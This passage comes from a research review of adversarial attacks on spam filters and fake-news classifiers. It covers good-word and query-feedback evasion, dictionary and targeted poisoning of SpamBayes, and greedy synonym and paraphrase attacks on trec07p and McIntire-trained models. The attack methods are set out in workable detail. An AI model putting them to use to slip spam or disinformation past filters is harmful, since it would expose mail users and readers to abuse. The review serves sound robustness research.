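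The judgement of the website may itself be second-hand. In *Share your work here*, a fast.ai forum user traced the McIntire labels through the Kaggle set and BS Detector to an existing classification of online sources. The Kaggle compiler left BS Detector's list unchanged and warned users that they might disagree with parts of it.

Fake-news collections can label the same source differently. *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* describes a collection called TDS2020, whose sources of fake news include Breitbart, a right-wing US news site, and The Onion, a satirical newspaper. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* uses a corpus of 80,000 articles and includes Breitbart as a trusted source in the half labeled real. A classifier trained on one of these collections would be marked wrong on many of the Breitbart articles in the other, even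 without an attack.

Labelling by claim avoids this but takes far more work. For the BuzzFeedNews collection, five journalists checked every post from nine news agencies over seven days in September 2016, along with the article each post linked to, claim by claim. The collection contains 1,627 articles. LIAR is larger because its entries are short statements that PolitiFact had already checked, but a statement of a sentence or two gives a classifier very little information to use.

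*FakeFlow* (2021) uses both methods. Its training articles are labelled by website, while its test articles come from Lead Stories, a fact-checking site whose journalists judged them one by one. A classifier that has learned only to recognise unreliable websites should do badly on this test. The test set merges the journalists' verdicts, such as "misleading", "no evidence" and "satire", into a single label, fake.

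What an attack on a classifier means depends on whether articles are labeled by website or by claim. A label based on the website stays correct when an article is reworded, because the source hasn't changed, but a reader who sees only the text can't confirm it. A reader could in principle check a label based on the claim, but an edit to the facts can make that label wrong, as described in the previous section.

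### What researchers do to the data before an attack

Robustness studies use stripped-down versions of the emails. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* removed all metadata and HTML from trec07p, and Lei and colleagues kept only the main content of each email. This removes the sender's address, the message's route and the styling code that would reveal hidden text salting.

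Converting the text to numbers removes more information. Lei and colleagues kept the 100,000 most frequent words, and words outside such a vocabulary are typically all replaced by the same placeholder. In one loan email printed in the 2018 paper, the placeholder "oov" (out of vocabulary) replaces both the size of the loan and the web address, which is one of the most useful things for a real filter to look up.

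elShehaby and colleagues went further with Enron-Spam. They deleted punctuation, symbols and numbers, removed common words such as "and" and "the", and cut the remaining words down to their stems. Their filter still labelled 98% of the unaltered test emails correctly. Evidently a filter doesn't need much of an email to recognise the spam in that collection. But this kind of cleaning changes which attacks are possible. A spammer who writes "5umm3r" has those digits deleted before the filter sees them, while swapping one ordinary word for another gets through the cleaning untouched.

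The news articles need less preparation. The 2018 paper combines each headline and its article into one text, and uses about 5,300 articles for training and 1,000 for testing. With a test set that small, an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way. For 99% accuracy on the roughly 7,500 test emails from trec07p, the margin is 0.2 points. Small differences between models on the McIntire set may therefore be due to chance.

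The largest change is that both attack studies ignored the order in which the emails arrived. TREC tested filters on messages in that order, so a filter could learn only from earlier messages. The attack studies tested on a random 10% of trec07p and trained on the rest, so their filters also learned from messages that arrived after the ones they had to classify.

A random split also makes repeated messages easy to classify. Spammers send the same text many times with small variations, and a server with many accounts will get several copies. Suppose a campaign appears in trec07p only three times and one copy lands in the test set. Each of the other two has a 90% chance of being in the training data, so there is about a 99% chance that the filter has trained on at least one of them. High clean accuracy therefore partly measures memorization. TREC's immediate feedback has a similar weakness,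 because the filter learns the label of the first copy before the second arrives, but it has to classify the first copy without having seen another.

### Shortcuts in the fake-news sets

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label within one collection but has little to do with what the label is supposed to mean. McIntire looked for shortcuts after a Naive Bayes classifier reached 91.7% accuracy, when a result in the upper 60s or lower 70s would have seemed excellent.

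McIntire compared how often each word appeared in the fake and real halves. The words most typical of fake articles included "Share", "Posted", "html" and "Widget", which are leftovers from web pages, and "infowars", the name of a conspiracy site. Seven of the 20 words most typical of real articles were politicians' names or similar terms, and most of the list came from politics. Political news probably made up a larger part of the real half, and McIntire didn't conclude that articles about politicians are more truthful.

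Publisher names are an obvious thing to remove, though they may not matter much in the McIntire collection. The fast.ai user searched its texts for signs of the source and found them in perhaps 5% of articles. The problem could be much worse in ISOT, where all the real articles came from Reuters. Reuters stories normally open with a place name followed by "(Reuters)", and unless someone deletes that opening, a classifier needs to learn only that word to recognize the real articles.

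Style is harder to remove. *Dac-Fake* (2025) gives some averages for a collection of 6,755 articles that combines McIntire's data with material from PolitiFact:

| Average per article | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Words and other tokens | 957.7 | 729.6 |
| Quotations | 18.73 | 3.10 |
| Web addresses | 0.019 | 0.199 |
| Third-person pronouns | 16.91 | 27.85 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.24 | 0.68 |

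Real articles contain more quotations than fake ones, and their greater length explains only a little of the difference. They have about 2.0 quotations per 100 tokens, compared with 0.4 in fake articles. This is arguably not a shortcut, since reporters quote people and a fabricated story often has nobody to quote. Quotations are easy to imitate, though, because a writer who makes up a story can make up quotations too. Web addresses are more clearly an artifact of the scraping.

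Dates may also help a classifier tell fake articles from real ones. Bogaert, Carbonnelle and colleagues say in *Can Fake News Detection be Accountable?* that the Kaggle set of fake articles covers 30 days around the November 2016 election. The real articles in the McIntire set span 2015 and 2016. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy just by recognising events in the news that November.

Bogaert and colleagues tried to build a collection without these faults. They first looked at a public set called FakeNewsCorpus, but its fake articles leaned towards football and its reliable ones towards politics. They then took 3,500 articles from the Kaggle set, removed text that the websites had added, and made sure that no website supplied more than 1% of the collection. For the other half, they downloaded 1,500 New York Times and 2,000 Guardian articles from almost the same weeks, all of them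 US or world news. A plot of the articles by vocabulary showed no obvious separation of topics between the two halves.

A simple word-counting classifier still reached more than 90% accuracy. This could mean that fake news is written differently from reliable news, but the matched set doesn't rule out other explanations, because its reliable half comes from only two publishers, each with its own house style. When the researchers later edited a fake article to fool the classifiers, one of the most useful changes was replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Mrs Clinton". The New York Times customarily used such titles in its news pages in 2016, so the classifiers may have learned to recognize the newspaper's style. The edited article, which said that Clinton had punched a bison and set fire to the American flag, was almost certainly satire, another example of how loosely the label "fake" is applied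 in these sets.

A CNN, an LSTM and BERT all reached 99.9% clean accuracy on the test portion of the Kaggle competition set. Professional fact-checkers would struggle to match that from the text alone, so the models had probably learned to detect something simpler than falsehood. Cleaning the data helps but is slow. *Fake News and Dirty Data*, a personal project on a similar collection, found that 95 of the "true" articles were just tweets by Donald Trump with no reporting. Removing these and others left 17,400 fake and 21,101 true articles.

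### Accuracy on somebody else's data

Testing a classifier on data from a different source or a later year shows directly how much it depends on such patterns. McIntire ran the finished classifier on 5,234 fake articles that weren't in the training set, but they came from the same Kaggle collection and the same weeks, so any shortcut that worked in training would have worked on them too. The classifier caught 88.2% of them, only a few points below its earlier score.

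Jáñez-Martino and colleagues reviewed dataset shift (also called distribution shift) in spam filtering and measured how filters perform when researchers ignore it. Error rates reached 48.81% in the worst case, close to the 50% expected from random guessing if half the test messages were spam.

That figure is the top of a range, so it doesn't mean that a filter trained on trec07p would fail this badly on today's mail. Part of the shift also comes from spammers changing their tactics, so it is hard to separate from evasion. But the figure is large enough to show that a filter with 99% clean accuracy on a random tenth of trec07p can still lose most of its value when the mail changes, even if nobody has studied that filter or written a message to defeat it.

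## How were the first word-based spam filters evaded?

The most popular spam filters of the early 2000s judged a message by adding up a score for each of its words. Spammers could therefore evade them by adding enough harmless words to outweigh the suspicious ones, and researchers soon measured how many that took.

### Adding up the words

A linear filter gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, which is positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests ham. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels the message spam if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$:

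$$\sum_i w_i x_i > t$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of word $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. Naive Bayes is a filter of this kind, because taking logarithms turns its product of probabilities into a sum. A word like "mortgage" that is 20 times as common in spam as in ham gets a weight of about $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. Logistic regression (also called maximum entropy, or maxent) and the linear support vector machine (SVM) use the same sum, but they fit all the weights together to separate the training messages as well as possible.

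In a good-word attack, a spammer adds words with negative weights to bring a message's score below the filter's threshold. For example, a loan offer containing three spam words with weights of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2 scores 5.0, so a filter with a threshold of 3.0 blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", "attached" and "Thursday" at the bottom, each with a weight of −0.8, the score falls to 2.6 and the message passes with the offer unchanged.

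The spammer can also disguise the spam words. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) gives the example of writing "cheap" as "che4p". A person can still read it, but the filter's $x_i$ for "cheap" changes from 1 to 0, so the word's weight drops out of the sum. If the spammer disguises the word worth 2.0 and adds one good word, the loan offer scores 2.2, so two edits are enough instead of three. But the disguise probably won't work for long. Once the filter has trained on a few messages containing "che4p", the misspelling becomes a stronger sign of spam than "cheap", because hardly any legitimate sender writes it.

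Adding good words to spam works because each word has the same weight whatever surrounds it. "Thursday" counts in favour of a loan offer even in a list of unrelated words at the end, and a list that gets one message through will help with others too. POPFile was even easier to attack because it counted every repetition of a word, while SpamBayes and DSPAM counted each word once per message. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) showed how a spammer could exploit this to get spam delivered.

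### Filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Every change to a message costs the spammer something, and every spam message that gets through earns something. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap between the message's score and the threshold:

$$\min \sum_i W_i(x_i, x_i') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \big[\text{LO}(x_i) - \text{LO}(x_i')\big] \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

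$W_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and LO is the feature's contribution to the score. In the loan example, the gap is 2.0 and each good word closes 0.8 of it, so the spammer needs three words. At a cost of 1 per word, the cheapest disguise costs 3, which is worth paying for a spammer who earns 20 from a delivered message but not for one who earns 2.

If every word is equally easy to add, the solution is to add the words with the most negative weights first. The problem gets harder when some words are easier to add than others, but with some rounding Dalvi and colleagues could still solve it in about half a second per email.

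For each incoming message, the revised filter then identifies which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. The filter can still label an innocent-looking message as spam if it is the easiest disguise for many likely spam messages.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on the 481 spam messages in Ling-Spam, with a penalty for blocking a legitimate message ten times that for missing a spam:

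| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Spam missed by the revised filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to each spam message got all of them past the ordinary filter. The results on Ling-Spam probably overstate the attack's effectiveness, since a few linguistics terms must have carried very negative weights. Using synonyms was less effective against the ordinary filter but harder for the revised one to handle.

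The test conditions also favored the revised filter. It faced exactly the attack it was built to expect, and each side knew all the other's costs and parameters. Dalvi and colleagues concede that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) object in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that adversaries in security try to hide this information.

In the version with added words, the game never settled down as the two sides kept taking turns, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Good words that the spammer used in one round became common in spam, so they stopped being good. The spammer then dropped them, they disappeared from spam, and in the following round they were good again.

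### Finding good words without seeing the weights

Spammers don't have a list of the filter's weights. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested how well a spammer could do by guessing, and how much sending test messages would help. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maxent filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, though some of those apparent errors were users' labelling mistakes.

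They measured how many added words were needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through. To calculate this, they scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half the blocked spam past the filter.

Adding random dictionary words to spam made it look more like spam. By 2004 most email was spam, and a lot of it already contained random words. Adding common English words worked, but most word lists required more than 1,000 of them. The best guesses came from comparing two public sources and picking words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam. With the right source of English, 112 such words were enough to evade a naive Bayes filter and 149 to evade a maxent filter.

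Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, got a much better result with common words. Meyer made 1,000 variants of one spam message, each with 100 common words added, and ran them through SpamBayes. It labelled 781 ham, 219 unsure and none spam. But the original message scored only 0.928, and SpamBayes's default threshold for spam is 0.9, so the attack had to lower the score only slightly to avoid the spam label. Lowd and Meek's figures are for a typical blocked message.

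In Lowd and Meek's attacks with feedback, the spammer needs to see only the filter's final label, spam or ham. The spammer starts with one message that passes and one that is blocked and, one word at a time, changes the first into the second until the label flips. The messages just before and after the flip differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold. Adding any sufficiently good word to the blocked message of this pair gets it through, so the spammer can test one word per message. The "First-N" attack stops when it has found enough good words. The "Best-N" attack also ranks them by adding a spam word as a counterweight and checking which good words still get the message through.

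| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maxent: words needed | Maxent: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Sixty thousand test messages is a lot, but the spammer needs to find the list only once. Lowd and Meek thought that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

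The maxent filter was better by the usual standard, missing 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes before any attack. But it was much easier to fool once the spammer had feedback. Its most negative weight was −0.63, so a single word could provide almost two thirds of the score reduction the median message needed to pass the filter. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was only −0.13.

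These word counts come from summing weights. Lowd and Meek also altered actual spam messages, adding to each as many as 100 words from a list of 1,000. Words from the First-N list reduced the amount of spam blocked by 62.5% for naive Bayes and 99.8% for maxent. Words from the Best-N list reduced it by 87.2% and 99.9%. The only remedy they found was to retrain the filter often.

### The attack on trec07p

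Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), ran a similar attack on trec07p. They took the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. All the training mail therefore arrived before the test mail, unlike in the later studies that split the corpus at random. They compared eight filters, using logistic regression and a linear SVM, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

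The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could change up to $n_{\max}$ words in each spam message, adding good words or disguising bad ones. The best strategy is to go through the words in order of decreasing absolute weight, disguising any word with a positive weight that is in the message and adding any word with a negative weight that isn't. The spammer did not change legitimate mail.

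The researchers plotted the share of spam each filter caught against the share of legitimate email it wrongly blocked (the false positive rate). A filter's score was the area under this curve for false positive rates from 0 to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and one that catches no spam in that range scores 0.

All eight filters scored about the same before the attack. As more words were changed, their scores fell at very different rates, and each reached zero at between 30 and 50 changed words. A filter with a score of zero caught no spam, even if the user was willing to lose a tenth of their legitimate mail. Logistic regression with 20,000 words held up best at every strength of attack, which the scores before the attack did not predict.

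Such differences probably depend on how evenly a filter spreads its weight across words. If five words carry most of the weight, the spammer needs to change only those five. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) compared four linear filters on trec07p, and again they performed similarly on unmodified email. Only two were more robust than the standard SVM, and the researchers attribute this to their more even weights.

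This was a worst-case test because it assumed the attacker knew every weight in the filter, which few spammers do. The attack also changed the lists of ones and zeros that represent emails, not the emails themselves. This matters little when the attack adds words, since a spammer can put 40 words at the bottom of a message or hide them. But disguising 40 words could make a short advertisement unreadable, and the experiment didn't check for that.

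### One good word on Spambase

Adding a single word to a spam message can greatly weaken a filter that has a small vocabulary. Rios Insua and colleagues trained naive Bayes on Spambase, an old public collection of 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, which researchers often reduce to the presence or absence of 54 words. When the attacker could add one good word to each spam message, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, although the 50% figure varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

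Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, reports a simulated attack on four models trained on the same 54 words:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% | 11.7 |
| Neural network (two layers) | 90.5% | 76.4% | 14.1 |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% | 24.7 |
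| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% | 28.3 |

The more accurate a model was on clean mail, the more accuracy it lost under attack. The random forest, a nonlinear model that takes a vote among many decision trees, went from the most accurate of the four to the least. Its accuracy under attack was 66.3%, only 5.7 percentage points higher than a program would get on this collection by labelling every message ham. Four models on one small dataset don't establish a rule, but Lowd and Meek's two filters showed the same pattern when the attacker had feedback.

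None of these word counts would apply to a mail provider today. Nine words were enough against one filter's weights in May 2004, and many filters also check things like the sender and the links. But if a filter's score is a sum of word weights, anyone who finds words with negative weights can still lower it by adding them, however recent the training data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* reviews later studies with similar results. In one, a single added word substantially reduced the accuracy of naive Bayes, and the altered messages also fooled logistic regression, decision trees and a linear SVM. Another found that adding or replacing words seriously weakened naive Bayes and SVM filters, while disguising words had only a limited effect.

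### Poisoning a filter that keeps learning

Frequent retraining makes good words lose their effect, but it also exposes the filter to poisoning, because the filter learns from mail that spammers wrote. Slides from SpamAssassin (2004) about its own filter describe a poisoning attack that uses words from everyday conversation. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) looked at data from an early experiment and found that the poisoned filter blocked more legitimate mail.

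Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), measured how far this could go. They attacked SpamBayes, using emails from the TREC 2005 corpus. Before some smoothing, the spam score of a word $w$ in SpamBayes is:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word $w$. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 20 ham messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.20, which suggests ham. If the filter then trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the score rises to 0.84. The score of a word that occurred in 200 ham messages and 50 spam messages would only rise from 0.20 to 0.43. Most words are rare, so a small number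 of attack emails can change the scores of much of the vocabulary.

The more effective of two realistic dictionary attacks filled each email with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings that a dictionary leaves out. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email. A user who keeps losing real mail may well turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

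Nelson and colleagues point out that "1% of the messages" makes the attack sound smaller than it was. When the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original training mail, so anyone who looked at the size of the messages would have noticed.

A focused attack is harder to spot. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the competitor's name, its products and other words likely to appear in the bid. In an experiment with only 20 target messages, the attacker sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the words in each target. This changed the label of 60% of the targets.

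The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or any false labels, because the attack emails really are spam. They enter the training data automatically if the owner retrains on all incoming mail, and are correctly labeled as spam if the owner labels messages by hand. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help, since the attacker can try to write emails that the current filter gets wrong. Any filter that learns word counts from the mail it receives is still vulnerable to this attack, unless something screens that mail first. A filter that stopped learning would be safe from poisoning, but spammers could then keep using the same good words indefinitely.

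## How far do synonyms and paraphrases lower accuracy on TREC 2007 and fake news?

Spammers got past the early filters mainly by adding words. Attackers who can only reword a text have less freedom, but they can still greatly lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018), replacing words in trec07p emails with near-synonyms cut an LSTM's accuracy from 99.1% to 39.8%. A year later, Lei and colleagues also paraphrased whole sentences and cut an LSTM's accuracy from 99.7% to 31.1%. Both studies also attacked classifiers trained on the McIntire news articles, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of spam filtering and fake-news detection.

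### Swapping one word at a time

The 2018 attack looks for the altered text $x'$ that gets the highest score for the wrong label, within limits on how far it may differ from the original $x$:

$$\max_{x'} J(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v - v' \rVert_2 < \gamma_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \lvert \log P(x') - \log P(x) \rvert < \gamma_2$$

$J(x')$ is the victim model's score for the wrong label. The limits apply to the two measures from the first section. The meaning measure compares $v$ and $v'$, the averages of the word vectors in the two texts, and its limit $\gamma_1$ was 0.2. The fluency measure uses $P$, the probability of a text under a simple language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Its limit $\gamma_2$ was 2 on news, so a text could become at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times more or less probable. Spam had no fluency limit.

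The meaning limit is weaker than it looks, especially for long texts. Replacing one word in a text of $n$ words moves the average word vector by only $1/n$ of the distance between the two words' vectors. A swap that would exceed the limit in a ten-word message barely moves the average in an 800-word article. The average also ignores word order, so reordering the words doesn't change it.

Whether the attack preserves meaning therefore depends mostly on which replacements it can choose from. For each word, it chooses from the 15 nearest words in a vector space that researchers had adjusted with lists of known synonyms. The nearest neighbours of "bad" include "rotten", "naughty" and "inclement". Each can reasonably replace "bad" in some sentences, but they rarely fit the same sentence.

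The search then works as follows:

1. Try each of the 15 neighbours in place of each word, changing one word at a time.
2. Discard any version that breaks a limit.
3. Get the victim model's scores for the remaining versions, and keep the version with the highest score for the wrong label.
4. Start again from that version. Stop when the wrong label's score reaches 0.7, half the words have changed, or no valid swap remains.

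This is a greedy search, meaning it takes the best single step each time without considering later steps. Trying every combination is infeasible. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered versions as $(T+1)^W - 1$ for a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each. For a 200-word email with 15 substitutes per word, that number has 241 digits.

For the same email, the greedy search tests at most 3,000 versions per step, or up to 60,000 for 20 swaps. It needs only the model's scores, but a mail provider doesn't reveal them. Lowd and Meek's First-N attack could use about 3,000 test messages to find good words that work in many emails, whereas this search could need 60,000 for a single email.

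Kuleshov and colleagues report in the 2021 version of the paper that the attack replaced about 10% of words on average and seldom reached the 50% cap on replacements.

The swaps were still often clumsy. The naive Bayes spam score for one trec07p email, a fake PayPal notice, fell from 98% to 0%. Among other changes, "dear member" became "dear lawmakers" and "billing information" became "legislation information". The word vectors evidently did not separate the bill a customer pays from the bill a parliament passes. In the news articles, "republicans backing Trump" became "republicans backing Obama", which changes a fact as well as the wording.

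*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four widely used methods of choosing words for synonym attacks often pick ones that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. The accuracy figures below are for texts that a program accepted as paraphrases, and a careful reader would reject some of them.

The software library TextAttack includes a modified version of the attack. It keeps the 15 neighbours, the 50% cap and the 0.7 threshold, but it uses the language model GPT-2 to judge fluency, never changes the same word twice, and doesn't change common function words. The original attack did change function words, for example "with" to "via".

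### What the swaps did to accuracy

The 2018 study attacked naive Bayes, an LSTM and a word-level CNN on both collections, and a character-level CNN only on the news collection. As a control, the researchers also picked valid replacements at random instead of the most damaging ones.

| Collection and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after random swaps | Adversarial accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
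|---|---|---|---|---|
| trec07p, naive Bayes | 97.1% | 97.7% | 15.1% | 82.0 |
| trec07p, LSTM | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% | 59.3 |
| trec07p, word CNN | 99.7% | 99.6% | 64.5% | 35.2 |
| News, naive Bayes | 91.0% | 84.0% | 9.0% | 82.0 |
| News, LSTM | 93.0% | 94.6% | 37.0% | 56.0 |
| News, word CNN | 96.0% | 93.3% | 71.0% | 25.0 |
| News, character CNN | 93.4% | 92.7% | 11.0% | 82.4 |

For the LSTM on trec07p, the attack success rate is (99.1 − 39.8)/99.1, or 59.8%. Of about 7,500 test emails, it classified roughly 7,430 correctly before the attack and 2,985 after it. Naive Bayes lost 82.0 points of accuracy on both collections, but the success rate is 84.4% on trec07p and 90.1% on news because its accuracy before the attack was lower on news.

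Random swaps did very little harm, with the one clear exception of naive Bayes on news, which lost 7 points. The LSTM lost half a point on trec07p, compared with 59.3 points when the attack chose the swaps. If the random version followed the same stopping rule, it probably changed more words than the attack did, since it would seldom reach the 0.7 threshold and would continue towards the 50% cap. So awkward wording alone doesn't explain the damage, which comes from searching for the particular swaps a model handles badly. A spammer who ran every email through a thesaurus without any feedback would gain almost nothing.

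Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp restaurant reviews and compared several ways of choosing the order in which to change words. Changing words in random order, but still picking the most damaging replacement for each, succeeded on 29.9% of reviews. Starting with the words whose deletion changed the score most raised this only to 33.7%. Choosing the right replacement therefore seems to matter more than choosing the right word to replace.

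Clean accuracy predicted accuracy under attack poorly. The three models on trec07p were within 2.6 points of each other before the attack and as much as 49.4 points apart after it. On news, the character CNN was slightly more accurate than the LSTM before the attack and 26 points less accurate after it. A clean test set doesn't show how far a model's score moves when someone replaces "loan" with "borrower", because ordinary writers don't choose synonyms to exploit a model's weights.

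The researchers contradict themselves about linear models. In the abstract they write that the attack affects linear classifiers "to a lesser degree" than neural networks, but in the discussion they write that it affects them more. The trec07p results support the discussion, since naive Bayes lost far more accuracy than either network. This makes sense because a linear model adds up word weights, so every swap has its full effect on the score. In a CNN, weakening one suspicious phrase may achieve nothing if another phrase triggers the same filter.

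The news results are less settled. In 2021, Kuleshov and colleagues published new figures for three of the four models:

| News model | Adversarial accuracy, 2018 | Adversarial accuracy, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9.0% | 51.0% |
| LSTM | 37.0% | 30.0% |
| Word CNN | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| Character CNN | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The 2021 version also changed the settings. It allowed 20 neighbours per word instead of 15, but only if they were the same part of speech as the original, and it aimed for a score of 0.9 instead of 0.7. Naive Bayes went from the weakest of the four models to the second strongest, so its large drop in accuracy in 2018 may have depended heavily on ungrammatical swaps. The trec07p figures are identical in both versions, which suggests that the researchers didn't rerun those experiments. If so, the 15.1% for naive Bayes on spam might also rise under the part-of-speech rule.

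### Why do harmless swaps change the label?

The 2018 paper attributes the errors to two causes. One concerns individual words and affects even naive Bayes. If "definitely" appears more often in real articles than "certainly", replacing "certainly" with "definitely" makes the classifier more likely to label an article real, even though the article's claims haven't changed.

Some of these differences are pure chance. Kuleshov and colleagues call a word spurious if it is equally common in both classes in reality but looks informative in the training data. Suppose there are $V$ neutral words, each making up a share $p$ of all text, and the training data contain $D_0$ words of fake news and $D_1$ words of real news. The expected number of words that look like evidence for "real", with a weight above some threshold $\gamma$, is approximately

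$$V\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{D_0} + \frac{1}{D_1}\right)\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Suppose there are 2 million words of real news and 2 million of fake news, probably about the size of the news training set, and 10,000 neutral words that each make up one word in 100,000. Each neutral word should occur about 20 times in each half. Then $\sigma \approx 0.32$, and about 143 of these words will appear at least twice as often in the real half by chance. An attacker can substitute one of them for a word in a fake article if the two are neighbours. With ten times as much text, the expected number of such words is practically zero.

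More data wouldn't remove every such difference, because some are genuine. A word can have several meanings, as in "awfully great deal" and "awfully bad". "Legislation" is probably rarer in spam than "billing", and a filter that learned this from a billion emails would still be vulnerable to the PayPal swap.

The other cause is in the layers that process the words after they have become vectors. These layers work much like an image classifier, and small shifts in the vectors can push a text into a region where the network performs poorly. There is little direct evidence for this. Kuleshov and colleagues trained an LSTM to withstand small shifts in its vectors, and its adversarial accuracy rose from 8.9% to 33.9%, but that LSTM classified DNA sequences, not text.

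### Paraphrasing sentences first

Lei and colleagues wanted to fool the classifier with fewer word changes. Their attack has two stages, and both end as soon as the wrong label's score reaches 0.7.

The attack starts with the sentence stage, in which a paraphrasing model generates up to 15 rewordings of each sentence. The attack discards rewordings whose meaning is too far from the original, as measured by Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance in vector space needed to move the words of one sentence to those of the other. It then makes the replacement that most raises the wrong label's score and repeats the process, replacing up to 20% of the sentences in a news article or 60% in an email.

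If that isn't enough, the attack starts replacing words. It computes a gradient for each word, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the word's vector, and picks the five words with the largest gradients. It tries every combination of valid replacements for those five, keeps the best, and recomputes the gradients for the next round. If each word has two valid replacements and can also stay unchanged, there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations. This stage may replace up to 20% of the words. Because the attack uses gradients, it is white-box, unlike the 2018 search.

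One trec07p email advertised human growth hormone. A handful of changes, including "many" to "several" and "a younger future" to "a younger potential", moved the CNN's classification from 100% spam to 77% ham. The altered email reads better than the PayPal one, though the attack also replaced "hormone" with "estrogen", a different hormone from the one advertised.

### How good is a greedy search?

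A greedy search can fail badly because it evaluates one swap at a time, so it can miss two swaps that flip the label together but do nothing separately. Lei and colleagues set out to prove that this can't happen for some networks.

They describe the attack as a choice of positions in the text. For any set $S$ of positions, $f(S)$ is the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only the words at those positions. An attacker who may change $m$ words wants

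$$S^* = \arg\max_{|S| \le m} f(S)$$

Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But it becomes easier if $f$ is submodular, which means that for any position $i$ outside $Y$,

$$f(X \cup \{i\}) - f(X) \ge f(Y \cup \{i\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y$$

If $f$ is submodular, the attacker gets diminishing returns, so changing one more word never helps more after many changes than after only some of them. If $f$ also never decreases as positions are added, a 1978 theorem guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase.

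Even if the greedy search is guaranteed to achieve 63% of the largest possible increase in the wrong label's score, the attack can fail. Suppose the best ten swaps would raise that score from 0 to 0.80. The greedy search would then reach at least 0.51, just enough to change the label. If the best ten swaps would raise the score only to 0.75, the search is guaranteed to reach only 0.47, and it might fail even though a different set of swaps would succeed.

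Edits have diminishing returns on a simplified CNN because each filter keeps only its highest value. Suppose a filter's highest value is 0.2, and one edit would raise it to 0.9 and another to 0.7. The second edit adds 0.5 if made alone but nothing if made after the first.

The proof relies on strong assumptions, however. The CNN must have no dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network) and no final softmax step (which turns scores into probabilities). Its windows must not overlap, and its final layer must have no negative weights. The attacker can use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. A standard CNN moves its window one word at a time, so its windows overlap, and it normally has negative weights.

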